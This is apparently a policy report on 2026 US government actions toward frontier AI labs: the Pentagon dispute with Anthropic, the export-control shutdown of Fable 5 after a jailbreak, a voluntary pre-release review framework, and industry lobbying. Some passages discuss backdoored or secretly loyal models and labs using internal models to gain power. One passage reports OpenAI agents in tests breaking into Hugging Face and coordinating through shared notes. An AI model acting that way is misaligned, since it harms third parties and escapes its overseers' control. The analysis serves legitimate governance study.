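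Judge Lin had also suspended Trump's ban by then, so agencies were free to deal with Anthropic. The officials involved were different and wanted Mythos mainly for cybersecurity, which neither of the company's limits covered. The comparison fits the idea that substitutes matter, but one case with so many differences cannot establish it.

If the idea is right, a lab that pulled far ahead, as Cotra expects, would weaken the Pentagon's position. Excluding suppliers too freely would also weaken it, because each exclusion gives the remaining companies more bargaining power. The September ruling strengthens the Pentagon's position, because Hegseth can now threaten a replacement supplier with designation even if he has no other company ready. That threat will be less convincing if the armed forces cannot do without the supplier's model.

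### Would this work against a lab that wanted power?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The best evidence for this is Michael's recollection of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would not want to make that call during an attack. But Anthropic was offering a way around its own restrictions, and the Pentagon was able to end the arrangement by changing supplier.

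A lab that wanted to dominate the government would have good reason to accept every clause the Pentagon proposed, make itself hard to replace and hide whatever control it had over its models. Hegseth's approach would not expose such a lab. It might even help the lab, because officials who punish suppliers for raising objections tend to end up with suppliers who keep quiet.

Michael's memo did warn that an AI model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, a danger that matters for a takeover. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version on realistic tasks before using it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. That was enough for Judge Lin, but the tests would not rule out the secretly loyal models that Forethought warned about. The Pentagon would face the same problem with any other lab's model, so replacing Claude did not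 solve it.

The broad reading of the 2018 act could be useful against a lab that was tampering with its models. Officials could exclude the lab quickly without proving what its leaders intended, which they might not be able to prove until it was too late. Under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, they would need concrete grounds for suspecting sabotage. That protects honest suppliers, but it would also give a careful conspirator more time.

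But both laws only let officials keep a company's products out of government systems and contracts. A lab that lost all its Pentagon work could still train stronger models, use them internally and sell them to everyone else.

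## Whether a government can stop a release: export controls and pre-release review

To keep a lab's model from the public as well as from government offices, officials need power over its release, which Congress has never explicitly given them. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary process for examining new models before release, and ten days later it used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

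### What the June order provides

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the NSA's director would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for those models.

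A participating developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed 90 days before public release, and the administration shortened this after companies objected, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

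The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was superb at designing weapons or speeding up AI research would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. But a model that capable probably would be good at hacking too.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or permit. This is narrower than the ban on licensing that White House officials have described. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a lab could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

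The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if reviewers had too little time to find the risks. It also noted that the order came with no new money.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so the company added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

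Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and none of them objected, a source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Government testers had also helped attack the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Some officials were already uneasy about Anthropic, however. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and the company then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

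Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that drew out information about software weaknesses, and they told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven hacking endangered banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

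Jassy may not have volunteered the information. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before the company could supply either model abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes it. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

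Americans lost access too, although the letter did not mention them. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad, because giving access to a French engineer working in Ohio also counted as an export. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and violating it could bring criminal penalties.

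Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used the rule on foreigners to block Fable for everyone. That seems likely, since they had spent the morning asking Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether.

### What each side says happened

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then acted reluctantly, and he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided everything by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

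In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself, and referred questions about the analysis to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require such a review.

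Anthropic agrees that it argued instead of withdrawing the model, but describes the threat differently. It said the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. It warned that if a flaw of this kind justified a recall, no lab could release anything, because every known safeguard has some weakness. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Her view may not be representative, because Anthropic had given her the report.

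Kessler's account is plausible if officials had been worried for weeks, as the report about the NSA suggests. In that case, Amazon's finding triggered the ban but was not the only reason for it. A careful assessment of the jailbreak itself seems less likely, because less than 24 hours passed between Jassy's call and the letter. Anthropic later wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers thought were strong, though they may still have considered the model too dangerous to release even with those safeguards.

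### A weak legal tool that worked quickly

Lawyers doubted from the start that the letter would survive a challenge. One regulation it cited covers military intelligence work by users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the ban applied to nearly all foreigners. According to Harvard Law Review, the same rules don't treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That makes it hard to argue that typing questions into Fable counts as receiving the technology. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

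None of this helped Anthropic in June. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after filing suit, which was fast for a court. If Anthropic had sued over the export controls on June 13 and won just as quickly, the order would have come on June 30, the day the controls ended. The government can therefore stop a release for two or three weeks even if its legal theory is wrong, but judges would have time to rule on a ban that lasted many months.

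### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think is impossible for any current model.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its own foreign employees. His letter cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Fable 5 stayed under the ban, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

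By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research.

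The government got more from Anthropic in under three weeks than the Pentagon had got in months of threats. Anthropic changed its product and agreed to closer supervision of later ones, whereas it had kept both of its limits on military use. It had more to lose this time, because Fable was its main new product and it had just filed to sell shares to the public, while a Pentagon contract was a small part of its business. The concessions were also easier to make, because Anthropic already supported government testing and had said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. The episode does not show whether a ban would have made the company give up something it regarded as a matter of conscience.

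It also doesn't show that the government got the safeguards it had asked for. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass but settled for better protection against one technique, which Anthropic said was harmless. The promise of early access to future models may have mattered more to them than the improved protection.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of trusted partners

The administration next intervened before a model launched. Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of what a source called its "Mythos-like" capability, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model since before the ban on Fable. On June 26, it released a preview to around 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new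 GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it generally on July 9.

The government got this delay without any legal order. An official had told The Information that Commerce was unlikely to extend the export controls to other labs, because they were a response to Anthropic's particular behaviour. But an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary route. OpenAI had already been cooperating, so the threat may not have changed its plans much. The threat would matter more to a lab considering not cooperating.

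Officials have described the process inconsistently. When the Fable controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, the White House insisted that companies needed no permission to release anything.

The government also gained a say in who gets a model first. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their hacking-capable models themselves, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases, which doesn't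 fully address who gets early access. Lutnick's letter of June 26 is better evidence than either statement because it includes a list of permitted organisations, but it concerned a model under export controls, over which officials had a legal veto. Under the June order, developers and officials are supposed to choose the early-access partners together.

### The August framework

On August 4 White House staff showed the finished framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The administration has kept the document secret, so outsiders know about it mostly from people at those meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials from different parts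 of the administration share the review, and no single agency is in charge. OpenAI has since put a later model, Astra, through government review.

The framework exempts all open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, whether they are American or foreign. That includes the ones that worry Washington most, from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The exemption makes some sense for a voluntary scheme. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

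The exemption also leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. If a company had published the weights instead, people would have copied them within hours, and Commerce could not have recalled them with a letter. For an open model, only a review before release could work.

### Could the ban have lasted?

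Some critics thought the ban on Fable was futile because other models could do the same things. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a computer with ransomware. He thought that someone would eventually find the flaws in software and that officials would do better to strengthen defences.

Anthropic's tests support this in the case of Amazon's report. The company gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers who have the report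 could repeat the tests.

These results do not show that anyone else had a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic says that no other model matches it at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials may have feared that a better jailbreak would unlock those abilities in Fable, which shares Mythos 5's underlying model. Showing that this jailbreak was harmless would not settle that concern.

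The closest substitute for Mythos 5 was GPT-5.6, which appeared in a limited preview on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 too, which they could do because OpenAI is also American. A release ban can therefore survive competition between American labs, as long as the government is willing to restrain all of them.

A foreign model of similar strength would be a more serious problem, especially an open one. There is no sign that one existed in June, so this cannot explain why the ban ended when it did. An administration official said when the ban began that Fable needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, the ban was meant to be short. A delay can help even when rivals will catch up within months, because software companies can fix flaws in the meantime.

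Other pressures would have grown the longer the ban lasted. The member of parliament Al Carns said British hospitals and companies had been using Fable, and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that those who control a country's infrastructure can unplug it. A long ban would have given American allies more reason to build or buy AI that Washington could not switch off. It would also have cost Anthropic's customers money and given the courts time to act. Substitutes are one limit on how long a ban can last, and will probably become a tighter one as open models improve, but the evidence from June does not show that they ended this ban.

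### Models that never leave the lab

Release controls are least useful against the danger that Ajeya Cotra and Forethought describe, in which a lab keeps its best model to itself and uses it to gain power. A government that reviews products before launch may never see a model that the lab does not plan to launch.

The June directive applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to its American staff or permanent residents. The legal case for restricting these employees is stronger than the case for restricting customers, because someone who handles a model's weights probably does receive the technology, as Harvard Law Review notes. Commerce could therefore seriously disrupt a lab that depends on foreign researchers, but it could not use the same rule to stop an American chief executive from running the model with American staff.

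The August framework may go further for labs that take part. People who attended the briefing said that during the 30-day review, employees would have only limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reads this as a possible restriction on the lab's own use of the model.

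| Who wants to use the model | Under the June 12 directive | Under the August framework, if the lab takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | Anthropic needed a licence | They wait for the review to end |
| American customers | No licence needed, but they lost access in the shutdown | They wait for the review to end |
| The lab's foreign staff | Anthropic needed a licence | They reportedly have limited access during the review |
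| The lab's American staff and executives | No licence needed | They reportedly have limited access during the review |

Late review weakens the framework, however. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a model may already have helped to build its successor before reviewers see it. The June order lets a developer ask about a model still in development, but the developer has to raise it first.

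The limit on staff access could discourage labs from taking part. If AI is already doubling the pace of research, a lab that returned to the old pace for a month would make one month of progress instead of two. A company with modest ambitions might accept that for a smooth launch, but one that wanted to get ahead of the government would have a strong reason to delay the launch, skip the review and keep using the model for research.

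AI models can do damage before they are released. During security tests that OpenAI traced back to early May, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the tests involved an unreleased model and that the agents had shared partial exploits and divided up the work through notes in an internal code store. OpenAI's leaders had not ordered the attack, so it is weak evidence about a planned takeover, but no rule triggered by a product launch would have prevented it.

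Commerce could try to control a lab's internal use of a model by demanding reports or attaching conditions to the lab's next export licence, but it would first need to know that the model existed. In June it learned of the problem with Fable because Amazon and other companies could test a product already on sale, but nobody outside the lab can test a model kept for internal use.

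## How far AI companies shape the rules while under pressure

The AI companies that went through government reviews in 2026 had also helped design them. Officials drafted the June order with a lot of advice from the industry, and Trump dropped an earlier version after a last-minute phone call from one of its critics. Companies and their backers were also spending heavily on elections, fighting over state laws and proposing limits on their own technology. They clearly tried to influence the rules, but it is much harder to show how often they succeeded.

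### What researchers have counted

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned industry's influence on academic research, nine companies' control over information, and only four donations and gifts.

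Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, a lab might publish its own safety policy, which lawmakers might then use as the starting point for a bill. Companies can also steer a discussion towards engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

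The interviews recorded what informed people believed, and the table may have prompted some of their answers. The researchers did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so the companies could not give their side. The results are also old, and donations would probably rank higher now, after an election in which AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars.

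Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025.

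The choice of articles made a big difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two people labelled each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful but does not show that another team would produce the same one.

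Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes, so it does not show that the companies got their way. It counts a failed attempt to weaken a law the same as a successful one. It also counts a company's complaint that a rule is unfair as "playing victim", whether or not the rule is unfair. Some of the most common mechanisms, such as disregarding privacy or copyright law, evade rules rather than shape them. The average Reuters article contained about two mechanisms around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have become more active, or journalists may have paid them more attention.

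The paper still calls capture an emergency. That may be right, but a count of attempts can't establish it. The paper's case depends on the other evidence it cites and on its authors' view of the public interest.

A third study found less industry influence than one might expect in the most formal channel, the written comments that anyone can send when an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. But a company that can call the White House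 has less need to write a well-referenced comment, and no law required Trump to invite comments on an executive order.

Measuring the companies' influence requires knowing what officials would have done if the companies had said nothing. That is usually impossible to know, but the June order offers better evidence than most cases because someone leaked the draft that Trump had refused to sign.

### The order Trump refused to sign

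By the third week of May, the White House had been working for weeks on an executive order responding to Anthropic's Mythos model. Administration officials were reportedly divided three ways. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, while Sacks wanted the government to leave developers alone. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look at their models.

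The draft executive order on AI followed Wiles and Bessent. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. The draft allowed a review of up to 90 days and already contained the clause against compulsory licensing.

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Officials briefed him on the draft early in the week, and he told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter review, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

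News outlets agree that Sacks spoke to Trump shortly before Trump postponed signing the order. Sacks reportedly argued that reviews would slow American companies down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice. Officials replied that companies could release minor updates without delay. Sacks also worried that a later president might abuse the system, and officials answered that the order would not bind a later president anyway. Trump echoed the point about China when he explained the postponement to reporters.

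The role of other technology leaders is less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta deny that they changed the president's mind. Musk wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what the order said. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came after Trump had declined to sign.

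The *Post* report opens by crediting Musk and Zuckerberg's calls with helping to persuade Trump. But one of its sources, cited later in the report, said the calls took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing. That timing fits the denials, though the same source said Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not go forward. Musk and Zuckerberg may therefore have had little to do with the postponement but still have made it harder to revive the draft. Nobody has published phone records that would settle when the calls took place.

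Some retellings present events with more certainty than the original reports. The newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* says that three interventions together vetoed the order and that Sacks told officials it was "just something doomers wanted". Axios attributed those words to an anonymous source, who added that Trump "just hates regulation". If Trump was already reluctant, it may not have taken much to persuade him. Gizmodo also mentions a report that he was annoyed because some chief executives planned to send deputies to the ceremony.

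Sacks's role is also hard to classify. He is a venture capitalist with friends throughout the industry, but he was also a presidential adviser with well-known views. His call could have been lobbying, advice or both, and whether it counts as capture depends on which it was.

### What changed in twelve days

The order came back because Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, kept pushing for it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. On Monday, June 1, Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review, and he signed the next day without a ceremony.

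The two texts are nearly identical apart from the shorter review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable difference. The signed version gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who also credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework limited to advanced models and with pushing, alongside another official, for the language against licensing. But the May draft already contained all of these terms. He may have won them during the earlier negotiations, but they were not concessions made to revive the order.

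One rough way to judge influence is to compare what each side reportedly wanted with what it got:

| Who | What they wanted | What the signed order did |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives | Compulsory testing of advanced models | Kept testing voluntary |
| Wiles and Bessent | A voluntary early look at new models | Provided one, for a third of the time in the May draft |
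| Some technology companies | A review of no more than 14 days | Allowed up to 30 days |
| Sacks | A shorter review, then no order at all | Shortened the review |
| OpenAI | The May order, according to a source | Offered a similar scheme with a shorter review |

On this evidence, the objectors won 60 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, called this "a minor win" for the industry and thought that Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document. But the table doesn't show earlier influence. Companies had advised on the draft for weeks, and by the time it leaked, officials had rejected compulsory testing, perhaps because companies objected or because Trump would never have signed a document that required it.

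The table also shows that talking about what "the industry" wanted can be misleading. OpenAI supported the order in May, according to Semafor, while other technology figures worked against it. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed version.

It is also unclear whether the public lost by the change. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) criticise how Trump made the decision, but they accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast-moving race and doubt that the government's testers could handle every model in the queue. Six models had recently come out within three months. Thirty days might be enough for a well-staffed testing centre but too few for the existing one. Anyone who calls the change capture would need to show that another 60 days of testing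 would have found dangers serious enough to justify the delay.

The process is easier to criticise than the result, because it favours whoever reaches the president last. Officials had spent weeks collecting and balancing views when a man outside the formal process called the president and undid their work, at least for twelve days. Companies that had supported the draft had not heard the objections, so they could not answer them.

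Sacks's main warning was that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory in practice. It soon looked more plausible than his critics had allowed, because within weeks officials had forced Anthropic's models off the market and asked OpenAI to delay its own. But officials did not need the June order to do either, so defeating the order would not have prevented these actions. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that the government would improvise under pressure if it lacked an orderly process.

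### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their backers also tried to influence who would write the next rules. The two largest groups were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. It opposed state regulation of AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim of punishing lawmakers who promoted such regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

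*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed campaign records and found that these networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent about 42% of that, or $21.3 million, on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill as a member of New York's state assembly. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

Bores's defeat does not prove that the money worked, because both networks could spend on the race and candidates lose for many reasons. He said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", but other legislators may have taken it as a warning. If lawmakers expect an expensive campaign against anyone who supports a bill, a company can influence the vote without giving the bill's sponsor any money, and donation totals would not show that influence.

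The groups were more cautious in the general election. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the same analysis. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If the complaint is right, voters could not easily see who was paying for what.

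Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate who had received the most help in the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had opposed that campaign and had itself taken money from an AI lab. The losing candidates might have done just as badly without help from AI groups.

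The split between the labs limits what any one of them can achieve and gives politicians a choice of allies, but it offers less protection against capture than it seems to. Companies that disagree about how strict a law should be can still share an interest in avoiding requirements that would burden them all, such as outside inspection of models they use internally. Voters would then see a fierce argument about regulation in which nobody with much money raised the subject of inspection.

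### State laws and the attempt to override them

Bores's bill was part of a longer fight over AI regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Most of the industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require audits, and companies usually have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

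New York's legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act with penalties of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced much of its text with language close to California's. The final version kept 72-hour reporting but cut the maximum penalty to $3 million, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

Both laws moved towards what companies had asked for, which is probably the best American evidence that their influence weakened AI rules, but there are other explanations. Companies that operate in fifty states have a fair complaint if each state writes different rules, and copying California reduced that problem. Some independent researchers and open-source developers had also opposed SB 1047. Each state still got its first binding law of this kind, so if this was capture, it was weak capture, which leaves the public with some of the benefit.

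The federal government then tried to stop states from going further. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the commerce secretary to use broadband grants as leverage. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major funder of Leading the Future, celebrated the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block the states", and many legal scholars doubt that a president can override state laws without Congress.

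In May, however, Semafor reported that the White House had allowed OpenAI to seek state regulation. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that would require outside audits. If the report is correct, the administration was letting OpenAI help write state laws it might like while threatening states that passed laws it disliked. This privilege is subtler than an exemption because the resulting rules would apply to everyone.

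The Illinois bill shows why support from companies is hard to interpret. It would have auditors check whether a lab follows its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe, so a lab whose framework ignores some danger could pass. But auditors would catch a lab that broke its own promises, which nobody outside can reliably do today.

### Europe's delay

European and American companies had long urged Brussels to simplify its digital laws. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). It also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. According to the European Commission, the ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and began to apply on December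 2.

Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically accepted the industry's call for simplification before the law had taken full effect. Many companies did want the delay. But the Commission pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and enforcing a duty that nobody knew how to meet would not have helped the public much. The postponement would look more like capture if legislators extended it again after the standards were ready.

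Leading labs were not the main beneficiaries of the delay either. The high-risk duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and fall heavily on companies that build or use those systems. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains them in detail. Companies took part in drafting that code, and critics complained that its human rights protections weakened with each version until they were optional. That complaint is more relevant to the labs' influence than the delay is.

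The ban on nudification apps shows that legislators could still tighten the law while the industry was asking them to loosen it. But it is a weak test of their independence, because public anger was strong and few companies would publicly defend such apps. Industry influence tends to matter more on dull questions, such as when a reporting duty begins.

### Limits that companies propose for themselves

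On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

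Such a scheme needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. If it gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction, and the proposed limits would stop a lab from going below a certain perplexity until it had shown it was ready.

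Perplexity is attractive as a yardstick because it is a single number that improves fairly smoothly as models grow, whereas exam scores stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Four days later, though, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within its limit while its models became more dangerous.

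This exchange is a good example of useful expertise. Few people outside the labs know how perplexity relates to ability in the newest models, but Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He works for OpenAI's main rival, so he had a motive to find fault, but others can assess his argument without trusting him.

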